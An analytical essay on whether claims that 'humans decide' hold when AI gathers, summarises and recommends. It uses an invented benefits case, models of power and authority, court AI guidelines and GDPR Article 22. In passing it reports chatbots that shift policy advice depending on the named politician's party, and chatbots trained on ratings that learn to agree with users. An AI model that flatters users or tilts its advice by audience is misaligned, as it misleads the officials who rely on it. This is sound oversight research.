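# Who really decides: checking leaders' claims of human control against actual decision processes

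## What leaders claim when they say people decide

Governments, courts, armed forces and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search records, summarise documents, rank cases and draft recommendations. Their leaders often say that a person still makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Amazon has reportedly said that its junior software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off changes made with AI, according to a column in The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. In October 2026 the judges of England and Wales said in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial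 Intelligence (AI)* that AI will support judicial decisions and not replace them.

People affected by a decision rely on such assurances because they need to know whom to persuade and whom to blame. The assurances are hard to check because "decide" covers several activities that different people or machines can perform, and because speakers move between reporting what happens, setting rules for what must happen, and promising what will happen.

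### The five steps of a decision

Most decisions in an institution pass through five steps:

1. Gathering information: finding the facts and choosing which of them go into the file.
2. Preparing options: setting out the courses of action that are open.
3. Recommending: picking one of those courses.
4. Authorising: giving the final yes or no.
5. Carrying out or stopping: putting the decision into effect, or halting it when something has gone wrong.

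Real cases loop back, for instance when an official distrusts a recommendation and sends for more papers.

In an invented case, Anna Reed, a part-time cleaner, claims help with her rent. The benefits agency's software collects her tax, payroll and bank records and condenses them into one page. In March her employer paid her three months of back pay at once, and a letter from the employer explains this. The summary includes the March total but omits the letter. The software then prepares two options, refusing the claim or paying at a reduced rate, and recommends refusal. It does not offer the option of writing to Ms Reed to ask about March. An officer with sixty cases to clear that day reads the page, notices nothing odd and clicks "approve" on the refusal. Overnight the payment system closes the claim, which the officer cannot reopen, and sends Ms Reed a letter.

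The agency can truthfully say that a person authorised the refusal, but not that a person gathered the information, prepared the options, made the recommendation or carried out the decision. "A person decides every claim" is therefore true of only one of the five steps, and the mistake that cost Ms Reed her rent happened in another, while the software was gathering information.

The early steps matter in real governments too. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, looked at the governments of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and found chatbots that do research, summarise documents and generate ideas for officials. AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those it expected officials to write. One prompt named the politician who would receive the advice and asked for an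 evidence-based answer. When the testers replaced a politician from the centre-left SPD with one from the centre-right CDU, or the reverse, the model changed its answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Similar swaps did not always have this effect, and the tests were too small to show how often it happens. Still, a minister who signs a note prepared this way has authorised a policy after software has already weighed the evidence.

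### Decision-support systems, AI agents and automation bias

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the last step to a person. Ms Reed's agency used one for the first three steps. England's Ministry of Justice plans to try out another in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes AI assistants that will analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial. A person makes the final decision in any such system by definition, so an official who offers that fact as reassurance tells the public what type of software the institution uses but very little about how it decides cases.

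An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human input between them. An agent at the benefits agency might request Ms Reed's payroll record, write to her employer, read the reply and close the file, all on a single instruction. The officer may then authorise the work only once, at the start, before anybody knows what choices will come up. An officer who reviews finished work instead may have a great deal to review. The Straits Times column cites an eight-month study of a US technology company in which higher productivity from AI came with fatigue and weaker decision-making.

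Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2025 paper by Medaglia that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people accept the machine's finding and disregard contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem or don't look for alternatives because they assume the system is right. The officer who never wondered about March made an error of omission. If the employer's letter had been on the screen, approving the refusal anyway would have been an error of commission.

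In an experiment at Volvo Cars, which the Straits Times columnist also cites, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. The experiment shows that a person with the power to intervene may not use it, though it doesn't measure how often a benefits officer will approve a bad refusal. According to the Bulgarian article *AI искове, AI съдия* ("AI claims, AI judge"), Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that the danger grows as AI becomes more reliable, because people accept the machine's answer when it is usually right, and that the human reviewer could gradually become a rubber stamp.

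### Four kinds of statement

When leaders say that people decide, they may be describing current practice, stating a rule, assigning responsibility or making a promise. Different facts would show each of these claims to be wrong.

| Kind of statement | How the benefits agency might put it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Description of practice | "An officer decides every claim." | One claim that no officer decided |
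| Rule | "An officer must decide every claim." | No such rule is in force, or it has exceptions that the agency left out; a breach does not make it false |
| Assignment of responsibility | "The officer answers for every decision." | Nobody can call the officer to account for a wrong decision, or somebody else has to answer for it |
| Promise about the future | "An officer will always decide." | Nothing yet; the first later claim that no officer decides will break it |

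The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, stated in its guidelines that AI "is not presently used for decision making", an unusually clear description of practice. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reproduces those guidelines in *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. A single judgment in which a Victorian judge let AI settle the result would have made the statement false. The word "presently" also limits it to the time it was written. The court issued new judicial guidelines in May 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*), and the older statement is no evidence of what its judges have done since.

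How leaders describe a decision also depends on where they think it begins. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements can be true if the ministry does not count structuring his thoughts as part of that function. AlgorithmWatch reasonably finds that hard to accept, because a minister who asks a chatbot for two or three further ideas is preparing options.

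People can break a rule that is in force, and institutions often write rules because practice has already gone wrong. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes a March 2026 La Presse report that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited nonexistent cases. Quebec's courts then adopted joint guidelines under which judging is the exclusive responsibility of judges, who may not use AI to assess evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons. A litigant can learn from the guidelines what a Quebec judge may do, but needs other evidence to know whether judges comply.

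Officials sometimes answer a question about practice by citing a rule. In December 2025 a member of the UK Parliament asked what assessment the government had made of the use of AI tools in the courts of England and Wales, and what safeguards were in place. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, began her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025), by citing the judiciary's own procedures and published guidance. This addressed the safeguards, but readers would need another source to learn how judges were using the tools.

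Even a genuine assignment of responsibility does not give a person any influence, so it is poor evidence that the person decided anything. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Ms Reed's officer is in that position if the agency disciplines her for a refusal that she had no practical way of recognising as wrong.

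Small changes of wording can turn one kind of claim into another. Cooper's line of March 2026 was a promise. At a later Pentagon briefing he gave a description: "Humans are always in the loop in this process" (quoted in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). That sentence does not mention any of the five steps. Tarabay, Tiron and Judson (2026) paraphrase Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that the United States does not let AI make lethal targeting decisions, which could be either a rule or a description.

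### The English judiciary's statement of October 2026

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued the position statement on 9 October 2026, shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the country's senior civil judge. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says the document "sets out how AI is used", which sounds like a description of practice. In the third numbered paragraph, however, the stated purpose is to describe "the expectations for the adoption, oversight and review of AI tools". Most of the text fits the second description better.

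The judiciary promises that AI "will be adopted to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Its central rule, quoted by Legal Cheek, is that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". Nor may the tools take over the judge's own work of analysing the case, reasoning about it and exercising discretion. Another rule requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judge also "remains fully accountable", as quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. A year earlier, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) similarly stressed judges' personal responsibility for all material produced in their name.

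Suppose that many judges approved AI summaries without reading the underlying documents. This would cast doubt on the promise, but the verification rule they broke would still be in force and they would still be accountable. The statement is therefore mainly a rule and an assignment of responsibility. It does not describe what judges do with AI output in live cases.

Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the judiciary has piloted AI for summarising and transcribing material, redacting documents, building chronologies and analysing documents, among other tasks. Several of these tasks are part of gathering information. The pilots also examined how much human checking the outputs need, which would be useful to know, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News gives a result. A judge can check that every event in an AI-built chronology happened by looking up the entries, but finding an event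 that the software left out means going back through the case papers, which is the work the chronology was supposed to save.

In an April 2026 lecture, Birss said that after writing a judgment he asks Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to identify internal inconsistencies. He said he does not always agree with its suggestions but has clarified some wording as a result. Rozenberg's *Judging AI* reports this along with other current uses, including anonymisation, where the software suggests edits to a judgment the judge has already drafted. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) quotes Birss as saying the judge "can use them or not". Birss specifies when the AI is used and what the judge does next, so evidence could contradict his remarks. However, they are one judge's account of his own habits and of what colleagues have told him, and they cannot establish what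 judges in general do.

### Human or AI, and which human

A leader who claims human control may mean that a human decides rather than an AI system, or that a particular human decides. President Donald Trump claimed both when he told Time magazine in April 2026 that he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions and that such decisions were for a president, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. If an officer chooses a target without consulting the president, only the first claim is true.

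Proving that no AI system decided Ms Reed's claim would not prove that the officer did, because other people were also involved. A manager set the quota of sixty cases a day, a policy team chose the income limit, and the supplier's engineers decided what the one-page summary would contain. The officer, whom the agency would name as the decision-maker, made none of these choices.

The question of which human decides also arises when somebody wants to stop a system. Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that US agencies should settle who may pause, override or suspend an AI tool before they deploy it. In his example, someone begins to suspect that a benefits office's tool is operating outside the assumptions on which the agency approved it. An agency may have a reviewer for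 each case but nobody who can switch the tool off without a round of legal, procurement and technical reviews. Sidney's article is commentary and gives no count of agencies in that position.

The English judiciary assigns different decisions to different people. The responsible judge must approve each AI output, while a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge is the "sole route for oversight", as quoted by Legal Cheek, of how the courts develop, pilot and deploy the tools. A judge therefore answers for work done with software that other people selected. The October 2025 guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers, some of whom may prepare material for the judge. If an assistant drafts a judgment without AI and the judge signs it, a human has decided the case, but the signature alone does not show that the judge did.

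## Formal authority and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right, under a law, contract or rule, to make or approve a decision. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome. The judge who signs an assistant's draft has formal authority over that judgment. Whether she also had effective authority depends on whether the outcome would have been different if she had taken a different view of the case, or no view at all. Political scientists and economists studied the gap between formal and effective authority long before offices used AI, and much of their work applies to AI as well.

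### Power as a difference in the outcome

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined power by comparing two situations. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep right anyway. A policeman who makes traffic turn left where it normally goes straight on does have some. Dahl measured the amount as the difference between two probabilities:

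M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A takes some action, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so the threat gives Dahl a power of 0.98 over the student's holiday reading. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 per cent, so it gives Dahl no power.

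The words "by means of" matter in the invented case of Anna Reed, whose claim was refused when a benefits officer approved the software's recommendation. The officer has complete power by means of her click, because the refusal goes through if she clicks "approve" and does not if she clicks "reject". But if she approves whatever the software recommends, she has no power by means of her review, because the same people would lose their claims without her. The agency can prove her formal authority by pointing to the button, but Ms Reed needs to know whether the officer's review can change the outcome.

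Dahl also imagined a company whose president announces new policies and immediately gets the top officials to comply. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president. Someone who saw only the announcements would conclude that the president runs the company. Knowing who proposed the policies first is better evidence, but it doesn't settle who decides, because the president may have rejected ten other ideas from the head of sales.

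Records of final decisions can also make people with no influence look powerful. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954, they had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. A senator with no opinions of his own who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would have come out in the highest rank. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem arises with an officer who approves every recommendation. Her recorded decision always matches the outcome, so an analyst who had only the agency's decision log could easily mistake her for the most powerful person there.

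Dahl limited his definition of power to relations among people, mainly to keep the subject manageable. But his measure does not depend on what A intends, so an investigator can apply it to software by asking how many claims would have been decided differently with another program or with none.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that power has a second face. People also exercise it by limiting decisions to safe issues, so that a challenge to existing arrangements never comes up for a vote. As Stone (2006) recalls in *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. "Two Faces of Power"*, they were criticising the treatment of power in Dahl's book *Who Governs?*, published the year before. The 1957 definition can cover such cases, since leaving an option off a list is an act that changes the probability of an outcome, but it is difficult to apply to them in practice. The agency's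 log records that the officer chose between refusing Ms Reed's claim and paying at a reduced rate. It has no entry for writing to her to ask about March, because nobody offered that option. To count its absence as an exercise of power, an investigator has to say which options a competent person would have listed, and the agency can dispute that.

### Why an approver ratifies

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can keep the right to overrule a subordinate and almost never use it. The paper calls effective authority "real authority" and attributes it to having information.

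In their model, a principal, who holds formal authority, hires an agent to look into several projects, at most one of which can go ahead. At the start, all the projects look the same. The principal's favourite would bring her a benefit of B. The agent's favourite would bring her αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. At least one project is bad enough that neither would choose blindly. Each then tries to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

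An informed principal picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, she ratifies his proposal, meaning that she approves it without forming her own judgement of it. She does this because αB is better than nothing and she has no grounds for preferring any other project. Suppose E is 0.1 and e is 0.95.

| Who is informed | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the agent | 10% | She picks her own favourite |
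| Only the agent | 85.5% | She ratifies the agent's favourite |
| Neither | 4.5% | No project goes ahead |

The middle figure, (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, means that the agent settles 85.5 per cent of cases, although the principal could lawfully overrule him in all of them. In one version of the model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. If α is 0.8, the principal would have preferred a different project in a fifth of the cases the agent settles, or about 17 per cent of all cases.

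She could check more often, but her reason for doing so weakens as the agent improves. When she is informed she gets B. When she is not, she can expect αeB, because the agent has a proposal with probability e and it is worth αB to her. The gain from being informed is the difference:

B − αeB = B(1 − αe)

This is also her marginal gain from checking, which she weighs against the burden of a little more effort. With α at 0.8, the gain is 0.6B if the agent is informed half the time and 0.24B if he is informed 95 per cent of the time. If the burden of each extra bit of checking rises in proportion to how much she already does, she will check the better-informed agent only 40 per cent as much. Lord Sales's warning that judges could become a rubber stamp as AI grows more reliable was about people's habits, but Aghion and Tirole's principal ratifies most of what reaches her even though she correctly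 weighs the gain from checking against the burden.

She is not necessarily worse off. Without any checking, she would expect 0.4B from the weaker agent and 0.76B from the better one. More human influence also does not guarantee a better decision. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a synthesis of experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. A leader might therefore have good reasons to hand over effective authority. He should then defend the results instead of claiming that "people decide", because that no longer describes how he gets them.

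The arrangement goes wrong when the principal overestimates α. If she believes α is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, she behaves as if checking the better agent were worth 0.24B to her, when it is actually worth 0.715B. Checking is also one of the main ways she could discover her mistake.

Overload is one of several features of ordinary offices that push the principal further towards ratification. If she supervises many agents and the cost of checking depends on the total she does, she checks each agent less. Under the same cost assumption as before, and with agents of the same quality, an officer with sixty cases will check each one a third as much as an officer with twenty. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run organisation always overloads its managers, because overload reassures subordinates that the boss will not interfere and so encourages them to look for good projects. Overruling software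 does not discourage it, so an agency that replaces junior staff with software loses this justification for overloading the remaining officers.

Urgency has a similar effect. A principal who starts to investigate only when the proposal arrives has to delay the project to study it. The less time there is, the less thoroughly she investigates, and if α is high enough she approves without looking. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished text before getting involved usually have to accept it.

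Adding approvers may not improve oversight. If several partners share the benefit of a project equally, each has less to gain from checking and can hope that another will do it. Under the simplest assumption about the effort involved, more partners means less checking in total. But if the effort rises very steeply as each person checks more, spreading the work can improve oversight. The size of a board is therefore poor evidence of how closely its members check what they approve.

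Agents may also have reasons to keep the principal uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, β is the share of his best possible benefit that the agent can expect when the principal chooses, and e is the probability that the agent is informed. The agent gains from helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. An agent who is informed 95 per cent of the time would need a β above 0.95, so he would have to trust the principal to choose almost exactly what he would have chosen. This reasoning applies to a department or a software supplier with interests of its own. It also applies to a program if the people who decide what it displays have careers to protect.

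An uninformed principal can sometimes still protect herself. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the serious options would harm her, and the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful option. The benefits officer could likewise send a case back unsigned until somebody explained the March payment, but only if she could accept the consequences of refusing.

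The principal may instead let the agent act without asking and keep the right to stop him afterwards. Stopping him has drawbacks, so she will do it only when letting him continue would be worse. Someone supervising an AI agent that has already begun to send letters and close files is in the same position. The easier it is to halt and reverse the work, the more valuable her right to stop it is. Ms Reed's officer cannot reopen a closed claim, so she has no such right once the payment system has run.

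Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring effective authority in a real organisation by finding out who benefits from which decisions, whom people in the organisation court, and how often superiors overrule their subordinates. Rare overruling does not prove that subordinates hold effective authority, because they also hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A superior may also overrule rarely because she saves her interventions for important matters. If she understood the other cases and let them pass, she was not merely ratifying them.

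### Take it or leave it

Information alone does not secure effective authority. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced a model in which an agenda setter makes a proposal that the approver can accept or reject but cannot amend. If she rejects it, a fallback takes effect. The approver may know everything about the proposal and still get a result far from what she wants.

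Suppose the possible outcomes are points on a line. The approver wants 0, the proposer wants 8, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own goal. If rejecting the proposal would lead to 10, the approver accepts 8, because 8 is closer to 0 than 10 is. If rejecting it would lead to 3, she rejects 8 and anything else above 3, and the proposer gets only 3.

Dahl's comparison shows how much her veto changes the outcome in each case. Without a veto, the proposer would impose 8. With a fallback of 10, he gets 8 anyway, so the veto makes no difference. With a fallback of 3, the same veto, held by the same well-informed person, moves the outcome from 8 to 3. If she could make her own proposal, she would choose 0 in both cases.

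In an office, the fallback is whatever happens when the approver says no. If a rejected recommendation goes to the bottom of a pile, counts against the officer's quota and leaves the claimant without money for two months, the officer may prefer to approve even a poor one. If rejection instead sends the claimant a letter asking for more information, the officer can be more demanding. Judging how much an approval is worth therefore requires knowing what happens after a refusal and who arranged it.

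The example is simpler than most real approvals. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its predictions depend on what the proposer and the voters want, what the rules allow, what everybody knows, and whether voters look ahead. But relaxing the assumptions does not always help the approver. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the proposer make a new proposal after each vote, adapted to whatever that vote left in place. The voters look ahead, and the proposer cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The proposer still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the original fallback, as long as the voters' preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings, including the division of resources.

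This result concerns legislatures. A single approver on the line can refuse every step away from 0, but a proposer facing a group can seek a different majority at each vote. A committee whose members want different things may therefore be easier to steer than one person with the same veto.

Lupia (1992) instead assumes that voters understand the existing situation better than the new proposal and are unsure what the proposer wants. An official who receives a recommendation from software that somebody else configured is in roughly the same position. Lupia examined when such voters can still get what the majority wants and when organised interests that control the agenda will prevail. His model includes credible endorsements. Similarly, an official who cannot study every recommendation might rely on a colleague who has, provided the colleague is independent of the proposer. A second AI system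 may be a poor substitute for that colleague because different systems may reuse the same data, as Hill points out.

### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that governments that use AI to search records and draft decisions could lose effective authority, as some Chinese emperors lost it to their officials. These emperors kept the right to decide, but they could not read everything or see most of the country for themselves. Niu picks three episodes because each isolates a different way of controlling what a ruler knows.

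Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some courtiers agreed with him, some stayed silent, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. Everyone at court knew the animal was a deer, but officials learned that telling the emperor the truth was dangerous, so the emperor could no longer rely on them to correct his chancellor.

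The Tang example concerns the order in which papers reached the emperor. After the An Lushan rebellion, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular civil service was slow. These messengers, who became the Commissioners for Privy Affairs, gradually gained the power to put some reports forward and hold others back. This let them influence decisions without forging anything. For example, if a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, it could play no part in that decision.

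In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in the throne. This left him and his successors with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began to attach a draft reply to each document, and the emperor either approved the draft or wrote his own answer in red ink. Approving took a stroke of the brush, while writing his own answer meant reviewing the matter from the beginning. In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the emperor was free to amend, but amending took so much effort that he often behaved as if he could only accept.

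Niu finds a modern counterpart for each. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to agree. Search software ranks documents and passes only the top few to the user or to the model that writes the summary. Drafting software produces fluent text that is easier to approve than to check.

The Tang and Ming comparisons are close. In both periods, whoever controlled the papers or the draft could shape the result without changing the ruler's formal powers, and the same is true in an office that uses such software. The Qin comparison is weaker, because Zhao Gao punished people who contradicted him, whereas an agreeable chatbot repeats the user's own opinion. A minister with such an assistant may decide badly because nobody objects, but the policy is still the one she favoured at the start. Niu selected these episodes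 to illustrate how control can move, and they cannot show how often it does.

Niu also tested one implication of the argument with data from ten advanced industrial democracies for 2016 to 2024. If digital administrations absorb failures internally, the public should hear of AI failures less often as a government puts more of its services online. Niu took the failures from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from press coverage and other public sources. Niu measured digitisation with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1, lagged by one year.

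The main estimate compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the probability that the database recorded any incident for that country the following year. The coefficient was −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498, from 80 observations, each covering one country in one year. This result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. A different model, a conditional logit, meets the threshold, with a coefficient of −6.337 and a standard error of 3.190. But it can use only countries that had both years with incidents and years without, which leaves six countries and 48 observations. Niu calls the study a plausibility probe and asks readers to treat the results as suggestive.

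Digitisation had almost no association with the number of incidents per million inhabitants (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.124). Niu concludes that digital government affects whether any failures become public, but not how many do once any have. This second estimate is hard to rely on because Niu describes it as covering cases with an incident on record, yet reports the same 80 observations as for the main estimate, which include years without any incident. The additional models in the appendix compare two types of market economy and leave out digitisation, so they do not strengthen the finding.

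A more basic limitation is that neither measure records who makes decisions. The index describes online public services, and a government can have excellent ones without using AI to make decisions. The incident database covers AI failures in general, many of which do not involve officials. Even a firm link between the two would not show whether software had replaced anyone's judgement.

Niu also concedes that a government may have few public failures either because it finds and fixes problems early or because it hides them or makes complaints hopeless. Niu leans towards the second explanation and cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients automatically, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-classification algorithm helped to label parents as possible fraudsters. Both countries scored exceptionally high on digital government, and in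 both the harm built up for a long time with limited public attention. These cases show that a government with few public failures can still be causing serious harm, but they can't be used to estimate how common this is, because Niu chose two programmes known to have failed, and a programme that worked would not have become a scandal.

Outsiders could distinguish between the two explanations by re-examining a random sample of closed cases, including those in which nobody complained. Finding few errors would suggest better government, while finding many would suggest concealment or that people had given up complaining. Counting public incidents in more countries or over more years would not help, because both explanations predict the same count.

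Niu's main practical proposal is that software should keep a list of what it left out. For a benefits claim, the list would name the records the software put in the file, those it found but excluded, and those it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. If the software had found the letter from Ms Reed's employer and dropped it, the letter would be on the list, and an auditor could check whether the same thing had happened to other claimants. If the software never searched for letters, they would not appear on the list, and somebody would still have to ask what it should have searched for.

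### Whether any one person decides

Some would object that looking for a decider is misguided because authority is spread across a process. Aghion and Tirole themselves describe a chain in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

Hill gives an example in which the spread of authority does damage even though nobody makes an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. At each stage some of the analyst's assumptions and doubts drop out. The executive then commits the organisation without the grounds that would justify doing so, which Hill calls a "formation–authorisation gap". Longer reports don't necessarily prevent this, because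 they can bury a crucial caveat that a short summary might keep. Hill's article is theoretical and does not measure how often such gaps occur.

The objection is right that authority cannot be divided into shares, so a claim that humans make 80 per cent of a decision and AI makes the rest has no clear meaning. Suppose that a refusal requires both a recommendation from the software and a click from an officer who thinks for herself. Either one can prevent the refusal, so by Dahl's measure each has complete power over it, and the total comes to 200 per cent. Now suppose that three officers decide each claim by majority vote, and all three follow the software. If one changed her vote, the result would still stand by two to one, so each officer has no power over the outcome, although together they could reverse it.

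It may still be possible to say who decided. Dahl allowed groups and offices to count as actors, so an investigator can ask what would have happened if the three officers had changed their votes together. He also warned against questions that are too broad. In a study of a large Southern city, researchers had asked local leaders to choose, from a list of forty people, the ten whose decision nearly everyone would accept. The answers suggested that a small group held most of the power. But the researchers had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, and different people might have led on each. "Who decides benefit claims?" is too broad in the same way. An investigator can ask separately who left the employer's letter out of the summary, who chose the two options, and who could have stopped the refusal. Each of these questions has an answer, even if it is a different person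 each time.

The objection also gives little help to leaders who offer assurances. If authority is too dispersed for anyone to name a decider, then an agency is wrong to say that an officer decides every claim. Hill observes that the right to commit an organisation usually stays with a few people, even when many others shape the judgement behind the commitment. An investigator can identify those few people and find out what information they had when they gave their approval.

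Some of the most influential people may not appear in the decision process. Shariff (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that when organisations use AI agents, the main leverage passes to whoever sets an agent's objectives and limits. Those people make their choices before the first case arrives, so they will not appear in a log of individual decisions. Shariff proposes scoring the gap between documented authority and actual practice in an organisation, using decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured interviews. He has not yet tried the method on a real organisation.

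## When a human approval counts as a human decision

If deciding a claim means forming a view of it, a person can sign an approval without deciding the claim. Officials who defend an approval usually argue that the person who signed it made the decision, because that person could have refused. The agency that turned down Ms Reed could say this about the officer who clicked "approve". It would be true that the officer signed and could have refused, but the officer did not form a view of her claim and so, in this sense, did not decide it.

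### Signing, and being able to refuse

A signature proves that somebody authorised something, but not always the decision that affected the claimant. An officer might sign a list of sixty refusals with one click. She might also sign a summary of a file she has never opened, as Ms Reed's officer did.

"She could have refused" is even vaguer. The agency may mean that its rules allowed the officer to refuse, or that the screen had a "reject" button. Neither helped Ms Reed, because the officer would have needed a reason to refuse, and the software had left it out of the summary.

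Both premises also hold for an officer who approves whatever the software recommends, even though her review changes nothing. The argument therefore needs another premise: that the officer's answer depended on the merits of the case, so she would probably have rejected a wrong recommendation.

Courts hold people to contracts they signed without reading, largely because the other party has to be able to rely on a signature. This rule determines who bears the consequences, but it isn't evidence that the signer thought about the terms. An agency that cites the rule to defend a claim of human control assigns responsibility to the officer but doesn't describe what she did.

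A more persuasive reply is that relying on somebody else's work can itself be a judgement, as when a doctor accepts a blood test from a laboratory she knows to be careful. An officer who had checked the software against several hundred old claims might have good grounds for following it. But she would have decided only that the software is reliable, not whether Ms Reed should lose help with her rent. The agency could honestly say that its officers test the software and then follow it.

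### Five conditions

An approver's answer can depend on the merits of a case only if several things are in place:

1. **Information.** The facts that would justify a refusal have to reach her, or she needs a practical way to find them. Ms Reed's officer never saw the employer's letter.
2. **Time.** Sixty claims in an eight-hour day leave eight minutes for each, without breaks.
3. **Competence.** She has to recognise a problem when she sees one. An officer who doesn't know that employers sometimes pay several months' wages at once could read the letter and miss its importance.
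4. **Power to refuse.** Her refusal has to change what happens. If a supervisor routinely reinstates whatever she rejects, it changes nothing.
5. **No penalty for refusing.** She should not lose pay, standing or a large part of her afternoon by saying no.

The penalty for refusing may be small and unintended. If the software accepts an approval with one click but requires a page of reasons for a rejection, an officer who is behind on her quota will feel pressure to approve each of the sixty cases she handles a day. Some people refuse anyway, even when it harms them, so a penalty does not prove that a particular officer failed to decide. But the agency cannot count on its officers to refuse when they should if refusing carries a penalty.

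If any one condition falls short, meeting the others may not be enough. Ms Reed's officer would not have known about the letter even if she'd had a whole afternoon to read the same one-page summary, and she might have skipped the letter if it had been on the screen but she'd had only eight minutes to read everything. All five conditions are matters of degree, and an agency should apply them more strictly when a mistake is hard to reverse, as it was for a claim that the officer could not reopen.

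### Token approval under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

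The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person who just clicks to approve. In guidelines revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Someone who routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

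The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that the human review was little more than a symbolic act, in part because Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. A company that relies on human review may therefore have to prove what its reviewers did. In a parallel ruling, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about automated processes that included scoring drivers for probable fraud.

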